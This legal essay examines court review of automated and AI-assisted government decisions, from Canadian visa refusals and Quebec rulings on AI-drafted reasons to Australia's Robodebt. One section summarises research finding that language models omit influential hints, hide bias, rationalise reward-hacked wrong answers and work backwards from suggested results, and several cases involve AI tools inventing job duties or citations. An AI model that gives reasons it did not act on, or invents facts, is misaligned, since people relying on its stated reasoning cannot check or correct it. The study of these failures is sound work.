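Two rulings from early 2026 involve the kind of stock reasons that Grammond criticised, but neither mentions Chinook. In *Shahriari*, the Federal Court (2026) set aside the refusal of a visa to Sara Shahriari, who wanted to visit a childhood friend for a month. She had worked for the same employer for over 21 years, owned an apartment and lived with her elderly parents in Iran. She had no family in Canada, yet the officer cited "family ties or economic motives" for staying there. Justice Turley cited *Mehrara*, but only for the ordinary rule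 that an officer must explain a conclusion that contradicts important evidence.

In *Farajollahi*, a month later, the Federal Court (2026) considered identical refusals for a plastic surgeon from Tehran and his young daughter. The officer wrote that they had no significant family ties outside Canada. The surgeon's parents lived next door to him, and he had visited Canada with his family three times and gone home each time. Justice Duchesne found both decisions unreasonable. The court had not objected to identical wording in *Espinosa Cotacachi*, where the reasons fitted the documents, but in *Farajollahi* the reasons fitted neither applicant's documents.

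Some of these refusals might have failed even under patent unreasonableness. The officers' statements about family in *Shahriari* and *Farajollahi* seem to have had no evidence to support them, and the refusal in *Safarian* comes close to the "clearly irrational" decision that Iacobucci described. Khosravi and Mehrara would have found it harder to win. Khosravi was applying for a lower qualification than she already had, and Mehrara was bringing her son. An officer could cite those facts as some evidence, and a court applying the more deferential test might have upheld the refusals even though nobody had responded to the study plans.

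### What an applicant can prove

The applicants who won these cases did so because the reasons for refusal were illogical or ignored something important, not because of the tool. Karas (2026) writes in *AI and accountability* that applicants must show how technology affected the decision but often cannot get the information they need to do so.

Comparing the reasons with the application makes up for some of this, but it is much weaker when software affects which applications get close scrutiny. Suppose the risk tool has found forged bank letters in many files from one town. The risk unit checks a truthful applicant from that town, her bank doesn't reply, and an officer refuses her because he cannot verify her savings. His reasons are coherent and respond to the evidence. The database may show that someone flagged her file, but she cannot test whether the pattern was sound or whether applicants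 from other towns faced the same check.

Processing speed is also hard to use as evidence that no officer reviewed a file. Mario Bellissimo, an immigration lawyer, told Daily Hive about a file in which the refusal reasons had exactly the same timestamp as the processing of the application, which made him doubt that anyone had reviewed it. The matching timestamps are better evidence than an estimate of an officer's workload, but the database might also have recorded both steps when an officer pressed a button after reading the file for an hour. Only the department could say which happened.

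Safarian, Khosravi and Mehrara each won a limited remedy, a fresh decision by a different officer. None of the judges told the department to process the new file without Chinook.

In *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on Administrative Law Matters, the administrative law scholar Paul Daly reads *Mehrara* to mean that officials need not tell a court more about their software unless the reasons given for a decision suggest that the software was used in a way that makes the decision suspect. He knew of no Canadian case that had met this condition. He links the result to the general rule that courts do not inquire into officials' private deliberations, and advises critics to focus on access-to-information requests and new legislation instead.

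In *Fair Process*, a master's thesis he completed after giving evidence in *Mehrara*, Tao (2025) is less willing to leave the courts out. He questions Brown's worry about elevating process over substance. Tao argues that failures to understand how the department reaches decisions damage review for both fairness and reasonableness. He wants Parliament to write procedural protections into the immigration statute, supported by a procedural code, so that officials get more decisions right the first time.

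Both men therefore look to legislation, but they differ on whether judges can do their existing job properly in the meantime. Daly is right that a single visa case is a poor way to investigate a government computer system, as what happened to Tao's 1,105 pages suggests. But access requests can only produce documents that still exist, which may include manuals and policies but not a spreadsheet that the department deleted on the evening of the refusal. Tao has the stronger argument on that point, and Battista's warning supports him. A rule requiring the department to keep the material would help applicants under either approach.

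### The federal directive on automated decisions

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets rules for the federal government's own software. A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts a system into use, publish the results, and update them when the system's functions or scope change. It must also give people notice before making decisions.

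The assessment places each system at one of four impact levels, from I (little effect on people) to IV (very serious effects). The level determines what else the department must do. A system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The duty to explain also grows with the level. Slides for the latest review of the rules, the Government of Canada's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation*, summarise it as a duty to give people "meaningful explanations about decisions affecting them".

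Visa applicants benefit from these rules even though they are usually abroad and not Canadian. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes non-Canadians outside the country and lists eligibility for entry to Canada among its examples. The rules apply to full and partial automation, so they clearly cover the triage models. Whether they cover Chinook is less clear. The consultation slides describe partial automation as a computer completing part of the analysis that leads to a decision. Displaying an applicant's age does not fit that description. Offering a menu of refusal reasons might, if the software chose which ones to offer, but nothing in the judgments shows that it does. IRCC states that it carries out impact assessments for all automated systems that support officers' decisions, whether or not they use AI. Read literally, that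 statement means the department should have assessed Chinook as well.

None of the eight judgments described in detail here applies the Directive, so it is uncertain whether a breach could make a refusal unreasonable. The Directive binds departments, but it is a government policy, not a statute, and a breach would probably not be enough to overturn a decision automatically. A breach could still count against a decision, because under *Vavilov* judges read an official's decision in light of the agency's policies and may expect an explanation when the official departs from them. In the published preamble, as reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the government also commits to using AI in a way that respects legality and procedural fairness, which are part of the law that judges apply.

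How much a breach helps an applicant would depend on which duty the department broke. If a level III system refused someone without a human decision, the breach would be fundamental, and a court could hardly dismiss it as merely procedural. If the department failed to explain a refusal, the applicant would usually win under *Vavilov* anyway. A late or outdated impact assessment is the weakest basis for a challenge, since a judge who agreed with Brown would ask what difference it made to the applicant.

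An applicant might instead argue that the Directive gave her a legitimate expectation of notice or an explanation. The Federal Court generally reviews such fairness arguments for correctness, without deference. The promise must be "clear, unambiguous and unqualified". Raja relied on a two-week processing time from the department's website, which did not meet that requirement because the website also warned of delays. A published duty to notify people is firmer than a service target, but an applicant who proved a breach would normally get the missing notice and a new decision, not necessarily a visa.

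The impact assessments may be more useful as evidence than as a ground of challenge. They are public, and the department wrote them before any dispute began. An applicant can read what a triage model is supposed to do and what checks officers are supposed to make, and then question the officer about what happened to her own file. Pjetracaj gave the court pages about the wrong system, and a published assessment of the right one would at least have given the judge a reliable description.

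## Reasons written by language models

Kémy Adé, a French scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, held a research post at McMaster University when she applied for permanent residence in Canada. The immigration department refused her in February 2026 because her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she had claimed. The refusal letter listed those duties as wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, programming and troubleshooting. According to *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), a lawyer's newspaper column on the case, she had never done such work or claimed to.

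The department disclosed in the letter's disclaimer that it had used generative AI, which includes language models, to help process the application. The Toronto Star, which broke the story in March, believed this was the first time the department had explicitly mentioned generative AI in an immigration refusal. According to the Star's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, the department also said that an officer had verified all the generated content and that it had not used generative AI to make or recommend the decision. Adé's lawyer wondered how a human could have made that decision. He asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file.

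IRCC's briefing note *AI AND AUTOMATION FOR IMMIGRATION DECISIONS* says that the department does not allow generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications". The department also says it is testing generative AI for summarising and analysis. Both statements can be true only if summarising an application is not part of deciding it. In Adé's case, the supposed mismatch in duties was the only ground for refusal, so whoever or whatever described her duties in effect decided her application.

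The refusal she received would fail under any Canadian standard of review. On reasonableness review, a judge would compare the letter with her employment documents and see that the officer had completely misunderstood the evidence. Patent unreasonableness does not apply to federal immigration decisions, but the refusal would fail that test too, because it rested on no evidence rather than weak evidence, and the problem is obvious even to a non-expert. Under correctness, judges would decide for themselves what her job was, though they almost never review findings of fact that way.

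The two standards can lead to different results when the error is smaller. Suppose the letter had said that Adé assisted with laboratory tests, when her employer had written that she designed the experiments, and the officer had concluded that she was a technician and refused her. A judge reviewing for reasonableness could ask why the officer ignored the employer's description. Under patent unreasonableness the refusal might stand, because she did take part in laboratory tests, which is some evidence that she was a technician. An officer checking the summary in a hurry could also easily miss the error.

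Agencies can reopen their most embarrassing refusals before a judge rules on them. The disputes that reach court will then tend to involve smaller errors.

### Invented authorities in an arbitrator's award

A Quebec care home, Centre de Santé Osman, wanted about $1.2 million from the public health authority for the period before its first resident arrived. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Under the contract, the home or its trade association had 90 days to file a notice of disagreement, but the association did not file one until August 2024. An arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as late. The home and the association asked a court to annul his award, partly because he had relied on legal sources that did not exist.

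Justice Sheehan agreed with them in the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). The arbitrator had cited five sources in support of his own reasoning:

- an article attributed to the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand, which nobody could find;
- two rulings attributed to the Quebec Court of Appeal and one to the Superior Court, whose reference numbers led to unrelated cases;
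- an arbitration award about a 30-day time limit in a contract, which Quebec's legal information service confirmed did not exist. The nearest match was a labour tribunal's ruling about a 30-day limit in a statute.

The health authority argued that the court could not find, without expert evidence, that the arbitrator had used AI. Sheehan replied that the ordinary civil standard, the balance of probabilities, applied. Every authority the arbitrator relied on was fictitious, so the judge inferred that the arbitrator had delegated his task to a generative AI tool and stopped checking the result.

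This was the annulment of an arbitral award, not judicial review. The parties had agreed to arbitration, and under Quebec's procedural code a court can annul the award only on a short list of grounds, which does not include unreasonableness. The court cannot reconsider the merits, so even a surprising or legally weak award stands. Sheehan annulled this one because the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure. The parties had chosen him from a list of ten and were entitled to have him alone decide their dispute.

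The arbitrator's conclusion may well have been right. The home and the association also argued that a contract could not set such a short deadline, but Sheehan rejected that argument, relying on a genuine 2012 Court of Appeal ruling that enforced a contractual deadline of 120 days for giving notice of a claim. The arbitrator could have found that ruling, cited it and dismissed the claim lawfully. Sheehan still annulled the award, because a party could reasonably believe that proper research would have led the arbitrator to reconsider.

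The judge saw nothing inherently wrong with a reliable AI tool. Decision-makers may use research assistants, clerks and help with translation or citations, provided they remain responsible for the drafting. He added that a false reference or the use of AI in drafting would not always defeat an award, for instance if the use was minimal or concerned a less important point. A court should consider how serious the breach was and how much it affected the result.

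He also noted that a reasonable decision might survive judicial review despite a breach of this kind, but he did not have to rule on that. ARIHQ therefore gives someone challenging a government decision a useful argument about delegation, but it does not establish that the argument would succeed.

Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the decision as apparently the first in which a state court set aside an award drafted by AI. Lawyers have already drawn stricter rules from the judgment than Sheehan did. Blake (2026), in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, advises decision-makers not to use AI in their reasons.

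*What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) summarises the guidelines that Quebec's courts have since adopted for their own judges. Judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, but not to assess evidence, work out the result or draft the reasons. This rule is more practical than a ban, though anyone who sees only the finished text will have trouble telling whether a judge followed it.

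### The same error without proof of AI

In November 2026 the Federal Court set aside a refugee decision over a similar mistake, although nobody had alleged that AI was involved. Canada had granted refugee protection to a Hungarian man named Horvath in 2016. The government later learned that Hungary had convicted him of harassing his former partner. He said he had known nothing of the charge and that the police force he once worked for had invented it. The Refugee Protection Division, a tribunal, took away his status in 2024 because refugee law excludes people who committed a serious non-political crime before being admitted as refugees.

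The tribunal had to decide whether harassment was serious enough. It quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had "consistently held" that it was. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that no such passage exists in the Court's rulings. Justice Grant said that he would have overlooked a missing citation or an accurate paraphrase of real authority. But the tribunal had taken its answer to the central question from a case that did not exist. He found several other errors and sent the matter back.

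Horvath's lawyer does not think AI was involved. The government had given the tribunal a great deal of case law, and he suspects the tribunal member misunderstood it and was careless. The Immigration and Refugee Board, to which the tribunal belongs, says it directs its members not to use AI when writing decisions.

Grant could compare the quotation with the Court's published rulings and see that the tribunal's main legal point had no support, so he did not need to know how the quotation arose. In ARIHQ the cause mattered a great deal, because Sheehan had no power to annul an award merely for getting the law wrong. A person seeking judicial review of a decision with a false citation should challenge the citation first, because she may never be able to prove where it came from.

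Sheehan's inference was reasonable on his facts, but it will not always be. A wrong citation can come from a typing error or a bad note, although five convincing references that all turn out to be false are much harder to explain that way. Mach (2026), in *Organization's audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*, reports that the Federal Court's chief justice has promised to review the rulings the audit flagged.

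Under patent unreasonableness, Horvath might have lost on this point. The mistake is easy to explain and obvious once somebody looks for the case, but a tribunal could rationally conclude without the invented quotation that criminal harassment is a serious crime. A judge who tested only the result might therefore let the decision stand, even though reading the reasons would show that the tribunal had never worked out an answer of its own.

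Invented case citations can do a lot of harm before anyone finds them. In December 2024 and May 2025, the Parole Board of Tasmania imposed conditions barring Susan Neill-Fraser, who was on parole for murder, from asserting her innocence through the media, social media or other people. According to SmarterArticles' *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (2026), the board relied partly on a document from its secretary that cited nonexistent cases, probably invented by AI. Breaking the conditions could have sent her back to prison for the seven years left of her sentence. The state conceded that the conditions were invalid, and the Supreme Court of Tasmania declared them so in September 2026.

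### Reasons with no visible error

Reasons written by a language model are much harder to challenge when every fact and citation in them is correct than when they cite an invented case, which anyone with a legal database can expose in minutes.

The benefits claimant in the earlier example lost her job when the only large employer in her district closed. An official sees her low score, decides to refuse her, and tells a language model to write reasons that answer every point in her application. The letter acknowledges the closure. It says that she has ten years of warehouse experience and that two warehouses within an hour's drive are hiring, so she will probably find work within six months. All of this is true, and the official reads the letter and signs it.

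If the official had told the model to approve the claim, the model could have written an equally good letter. That letter might have included the facts that the claimant has no car, that both warehouses want night staff, and that most people in her district who lose a job are still looking for work six months later. Each letter justifies its result, but neither shows that the official looked only at the score.

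The refusal would probably survive review under both patent unreasonableness and *Vavilov*, because the letter fits the evidence and answers the claimant's arguments. The letter is also much better than the stock sentences from Chinook's menu, because the model writes new text for each file. The closer reading that helped applicants such as Khosravi and Mehrara would reveal no flaw in this letter.

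An official could play a large or small part in such a decision and still send the same letter. She might study the file, settle on her grounds and ask the model only to tidy her notes, which few people would object to. She might choose the result and leave the model to find the grounds, as in the example. Or she might let the model choose both, which is close to what American officials did when they used a chatbot to help cancel grants.

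### Whether the origin of reasons matters

Robert Diab, a Canadian law professor, argues that *Vavilov* directs courts to judge the reasons an official has stated, not where they came from. On this view, reasons a model generated can support a decision if they meet the same standard as reasons a person wrote.

Much of the existing law supports him. The majority in *Vavilov* did not tell judges to find out who drafted the reasons or what the official was thinking, and in *Haghshenas* Justice Brown still reviewed the decision itself even though software had been used. Officials have long borrowed wording from templates and colleagues.

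The same approach can help applicants, who do not have to investigate the software if they can show that the reasons are empty. Cassandra Fultz of DF Immigration, quoted in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, often sees refusals stating only that the purpose of a trip is inconsistent with a temporary stay. She considers it almost irrelevant whether a person or a machine produced that wording, because it fails *Vavilov* either way.

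Diab's position also has practical appeal. If software can draft a full reply in seconds, a heavy workload is a weaker excuse for thin reasons, and judges could start to expect fuller ones.

Opponents reply that a court reviewing generated reasons may not be reviewing the actual basis for the decision. If the claimant's score decided her case, the passage about warehouses is a justification added afterwards. Canadian courts already reject such justifications when a government lawyer offers them, as in *Safarian*. In the benefits example, the justification is added a minute before the official signs the letter instead of a year later in court, and it appears in the letter as the official's own.

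That difference in timing matters somewhat, because an official who reads the generated reasons before signing can still reject them and change the result, which a lawyer in court cannot do. If she really considers them and agrees, they become her reasons even though she did not think of them first. The objection is strongest when she signs without reading, and Adé's letter suggests that this can happen despite an assurance of human verification.

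Frank Pasquale, an American legal scholar who wrote *The Black Box Society* (2015), objects instead that public officials have a duty to think and cannot delegate it. Even a perfect letter would not answer this objection, because the person affected is owed an official's attention as well as a sound text.

Quebec Superior Court precedent explains what might be lost when a model writes the reasons. Sheehan cited an appeal ruling in which the judges said that decision-makers often realize their first impression was wrong only when they try to write reasons for it. The Supreme Court of Canada made a similar point in *Baker*. If the official had written the claimant's refusal herself, she might have looked up the warehouses, noticed the night shifts and approved the claim. Because the model wrote it, she didn't have to do that work, and nobody can tell from the letter that she might have changed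 her mind.

The immigration department (IRCC) accepts part of this argument. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* says that AI "lacks nuanced understanding and ethical judgment". Someone could think today's models understand more than that and still agree with Pasquale, because his objection is about who owes the duty, not who would perform it better.

### People rationalise too

The reasons people give for a decision may not describe what produced it either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described asking shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. When asked whether position could have mattered, virtually all of them denied it.

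Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. Most people did not notice the swap, and many explained why they had preferred the face they were given, sometimes pointing to features that only that face had. They sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and an official who signs a generated letter in good faith does something close to this.

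These findings help Diab, since it would be odd to require proof that reasons are the real ones only when software did the drafting.

They weaken Pasquale's argument less. An official can give the file her honest attention even if she does not fully understand her own mind. Having to write reasons also puts some pressure on an official whose own reason is bad. If she cannot find a good one, she may change the result, or she may write something so poor that a court notices, as the officer in *Safarian* did. A language model removes much of that pressure because it can produce a respectable reason for almost any result.

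Diab is probably right about reasonableness review as Canadian courts now practise it. Pasquale's objection works better as a separate complaint that the official never made the decision, which is roughly how Sheehan treated the problem in ARIHQ. That route has an advantage in British Columbia, because patent unreasonableness does not apply if a court regards the complaint as one about procedural fairness.

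The challenger would still need evidence. The home in ARIHQ could point to invented cases, but the benefits claimant's letter contains no false statements to point to.

### Experiments on models' stated reasoning

An agency might offer the model's written reasoning as evidence. Many language models write out lengthy reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the agency kept this text, a judge could apparently read why the model recommended a refusal. Researchers have tested whether the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer.

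Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so a judge should not take length as a sign that the reasons given are complete.

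The team also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and the training rewarded them for choosing it. The models learned to choose the wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions. In five of the six settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, and they often argued that the wrong answer was right.

Planted hints are artificial, and a model may have no particular reason to mention one. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) tested models without them, using pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. A model that answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, cannot be reporting a consistent view of the facts. The paper found a systematic pattern of this kind in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.37% for R1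 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

Both R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet thus did badly on the first test and very well on the second. Contradicting oneself about geography is a cruder failure than not mentioning something that influenced the answer. But the omission matters more in a benefits case, where distance or nationality may have affected the result without appearing in the reasons.

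In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks gave models a task closer to an official's work, choosing which job applicants to interview, and varied the applicants' apparent race and sex. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top tenth, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The chain of thought showed no sign of this bias and contained ordinary comments about qualifications.

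Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was the schoolbook method of carrying the one. In a second test, the researchers gave the model a calculation too hard for it and suggested an answer. The model worked backwards from the suggestion to find an intermediate figure that would lead to it. An official who tells a model to refuse a claim and then asks for reasons risks getting reasons worked out backwards from the refusal.

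METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got a different result when it repeated the hint experiments with hints that were harder to use, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to work through several steps to use a hint, the steps almost always appeared in its chain of thought. A judge might therefore learn something from the written steps behind a complicated calculation of income, but a preference for one nationality over another could go unrecorded because the model doesn't need to work through any steps to apply it.

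All these models are old, and the rates for current ones may be very different. The experiments also tested text that a model wrote before answering. A refusal letter that a model writes after an official has chosen the result is even weaker evidence of why the decision was made, since the model may never have been told the real reason.

### Testing the decision instead of reading the reasons

The researchers changed one thing, ran the model again and compared the answers. This method would suit a court better than relying on the chain of thought. If a model recommended refusing a claimant, an expert could submit her file 100 times unchanged and 100 times with an address near the benefits office. If the model recommended refusal 80 times in the first set and 50 times in the second, and none of the letters mentioned distance, that would be good evidence that distance influenced the recommendations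 and that the letters left it out.

On reasonableness review, the claimant could argue that the official reached the decision on an improper basis, even if the letter looks sensible. The same figures might not be enough under British Columbia's statutory test for discretionary decisions. Changing the address removed 30 of the 80 refusals (37.5%), and the ministry would say that an irrelevant factor with that share did not predominate.

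A model's recommendation is easier to test this way than an official's, even though the model is opaque, because an official cannot decide the same file 200 times without remembering it. But the expert would need the exact version of the model, its settings, the instructions and everything the official gave it. These would have to come from the agency, which may not have kept any of them.

The official's instructions to the model would matter even if nobody could rerun it. If she typed "refuse this application and give reasons", the log would show that she chose the result before the model supplied any grounds. If she typed two paragraphs of her own analysis and asked for clearer wording, a complaint about delegation would largely fail. An agency might object that the log reveals private deliberations, which courts usually protect so that officials can think freely before they decide. That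 is a poor reason to withhold the log, because it is the only evidence of whether they did so.

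## Robodebt and errors repeated across many decisions

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated system that the Australian government used from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. Its central calculation was a division that anyone could check by hand, and it did not depend on a predictive model. The system still ran for more than four years before the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was invalid.

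### The averaging error

Australian law applied the income test for benefits to each fortnight separately, so recipients reported their earnings every fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared these reports with tax office records, which could give a single total for a much longer period. The software divided that total equally among the fortnights and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

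A hypothetical benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A casual worker is listed as a warehouse's employee all year. She earns $2,600 in each of the first ten fortnights and claims nothing. The warehouse then has no shifts for her, so she truthfully reports no income for the other 16 fortnights and receives the full benefit, $8,000 in all. Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

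| Per fortnight | First 10 fortnights | Last 16 fortnights |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Actual earnings | $2,600 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | $50 |

The software would calculate that she was overpaid $450 in each of the last 16 fortnights and charge her $7,200, although she owes nothing. If she had earned a steady $1,000 and hidden it, the debt would be correct, but the annual total in her tax record would be the same in both cases.

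The system first sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update her income. Many people struggled to find payslips and bank statements from years earlier. If the person did not explain the discrepancy, the system treated the averaged figures as correct. The government could then take the alleged debt from her tax refunds or bank account.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,100 each. It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

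### Four years without a court ruling

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the department responsible for welfare policy warned that averaging might not be consistent with a statute that required actual fortnightly income. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 included the department's advice that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards said that no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, made these findings, which Justice Beach (2026) quoted in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

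People who challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often got the right answer. By the end of May 2017 the tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions. But each decision settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal generally did not publish its first-level welfare rulings, so other recipients were unlikely to hear of them. People who had won had no reason to go to court. The government could have appealed but did not, and it kept using the software. Murphy wrote that the government could have spared people much of the hardship by following the rulings or by appealing them to get a court's decision.

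On 27 November 2019 the government conceded a test case, *Amato*, consenting to declarations that the information before the decision-maker could not show that the debt was owed. Eight days earlier, Katherine Prygodicz and others had started a class action. In 2020 the government cancelled the unpaid debts and promised to refund what it had collected. It settled the class action on the first day of trial, and Justice Murphy approved the payment of a further $112 million in June 2021. He saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy.

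The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen. They supported a new claim for misfeasance in public office. That claim requires proof that an official knew an act was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and had a similar state of mind about the harm. In June 2026 Beach set aside the approval of the first settlement and approved a second, worth up to $548.5 million on top of the earlier $112 million. People who had repaid averaged debts can take a fixed $1,750 or ask for an individual assessment. The last individual payments should arrive by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

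The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so much of it is money the government was never entitled to.

### Whether deference would have mattered

The casual worker's debt would probably fail even under patent unreasonableness. A government lawyer could argue that the annual total is some evidence of what she earned each fortnight, and weak evidence can be enough under that test. But the declarations in *Amato* treated such information as unable to support the debt, which is close to a finding of no evidence. The worker could also argue that the department misread the law by replacing fortnightly income with an average, and that the statute could not rationally support that reading. The defect is also easy to explain once identified, which fits Iacobucci's description in *Ryan*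 of a patently unreasonable defect.

Australian judges would not have deferred on that legal question anyway. Huggins explains in *Addressing Disconnection* that under the constitution only courts can conclusively interpret a statute, so they do not defer to officials' readings of ambiguous provisions. Robodebt lasted more than four years, and a stricter standard of review could not have shortened it, because nobody had obtained a court ruling on the averaging rule.

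Cost was part of the reason. The reasonable legal costs of the class action came to $8.4 million by 2021, about 2,000 times the average debt. The claimants' law firm worked on a no-win, no-fee basis, and Murphy thought nobody could have brought the case otherwise. Someone facing a $4,100 debt might reasonably pay it even if she is sure she would win.

### Reviewing the coded rule

Under one proposal, courts would review the software's rule as a question of law, separately from any individual result. A judge would find out what the program does, compare that with the statute and declare whether the agency may use the program. If the rule was unlawful, the agency would have to reopen every decision that depended on it.

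Murphy's 2021 declaration shows what such a ruling could look like. It covers people whose benefits depended on fortnightly income. A debt was invalid if the government assumed that such a person had earned more than she reported, relied only on averaged tax data, and had no evidence that her earnings were steady. An agency can apply those conditions to hundreds of thousands of files without a judge reading any of them. The declaration does not invalidate a debt based on averaging if the person's employer confirms that she earned the same every fortnight.

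This method suits errors made when programmers turn a statute into code. Huggins explains that code has a narrower vocabulary than ordinary language, and that programmers prefer yes-or-no questions and often lack legal training. Even a correctly coded rule could soon be out of date, because Parliament amended Australia's main social security statute about once a month on average between 2013 and 2017. A judge can find such errors without knowing anything about a particular claimant. She can also see whether a program always refuses when the statute gives an official a choice.

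The court would need to examine the running program as well as the written specification, because a bug can make them differ. Australian federal courts can rule only on a "matter", meaning a dispute about someone's immediate rights, duties or liabilities, so they cannot check a system's legal basis while designers are still building it. A recipient with a debt letter has such a dispute, but the agency might end it by cancelling her debt. A class action makes it harder for the agency to end the case that way, and English proposals for grouping similar cases have a related aim.

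Australian challengers may also have to prove that an automated result is legally a decision. In *Pintarich*, a 2018 tax case that Huggins discusses, the majority treated a human mental process as part of making a decision. Software that issues a debt notice by itself has no such process. Reviewing the rule would largely avoid this problem, since people chose it even if nobody considered the individual case.

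A Canadian court would normally still review the rule for reasonableness, even on a question of law. That would probably not change the outcome for an error as plain as Robodebt's.

### Models with no stated rule

A trained model has no line of code that a judge can compare with the statute in this way. Its designers still make choices that a court can review as questions of law, including what the model predicts, which inputs it receives and what score leads to a refusal. In the earlier benefits example, a court could hold that the model was built to answer the wrong question, because it predicted when payments would stop and the statutory question was how long the need would last.

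A rule that a model has learned is harder to review than one that someone programmed. Suppose the Australian government had trained a model on caseworkers' past debt decisions instead of programming the averaging rule. If the caseworkers had often averaged incomes, the model might have learned to do roughly the same without anyone programming it to.

If the model's only income input was the annual total, the list of inputs would prove that it could not apply a fortnightly test. If it also received fortnightly reports, an expert would have to test it, for example on two people who each earned $26,000, one at a steady rate and the other in only ten fortnights. Similar debts would suggest that the model was averaging, but one pair would not prove much. The court would have to decide how many pairs were enough and how often the model had to go wrong before its use was unlawful. These are largely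 questions about evidence, like those about statistical disparities between groups, and Canadian judges would usually defer to a tribunal's answers. The vendor could also retrain the model, so that the ruling applied to a version no longer in use.

The proposal therefore works well for instructions that people wrote, but only partly for trained models. It would still have been enough for Robodebt.

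### Australian legislation in 2026

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated services and establish a body to monitor and audit them. Hall & Wilcox's *Automated decision-making*, a law firm's summary, notes that the framework was meant to include a clear path to review. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. There is still no general statute, but in July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing the framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

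Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September 2026. It would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments and would require risk assessments, explanations and a public register of systems, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site. The bill has not passed, and a press report on Kate Chaney MP's website (2026) says the government is unlikely to support it.

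The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who commission federal legislation, requires express legislative authority before a system can make a decision under a statute. The statute must also name, by position or title, the person responsible for the decision, who is usually treated as having made it. That should deal with most of the difficulty in *Pintarich*, although the named person may be a minister who has never seen the file.

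Parliament has meanwhile been dealing with automation one programme at a time. A bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, provided for computers to make "evaluative determinations", including exercises of discretion. Weisenberger (2026) reports in *Robodebt encore?* that it passed in August 2026. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, had warned that automated decisions under the bill would be harder to review.

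In aged care, the government made an assessment tool mandatory in November 2025. Human assessors collected the data but could not override the tool's classification, which affected how much funding a person received. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) criticised automated assessments because a tribunal could only send the results back for the system to decide again. Someone who won such a challenge would be worse off than someone who beat a Robodebt claim at the tribunal and at least no longer owed the money. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) quotes Chaney as saying that a later fix applies only where the aged care result is "clearly incorrect". That threshold resembles patent unreasonableness, but it limits the officials who are supposed to correct the tool, before any court is involved.

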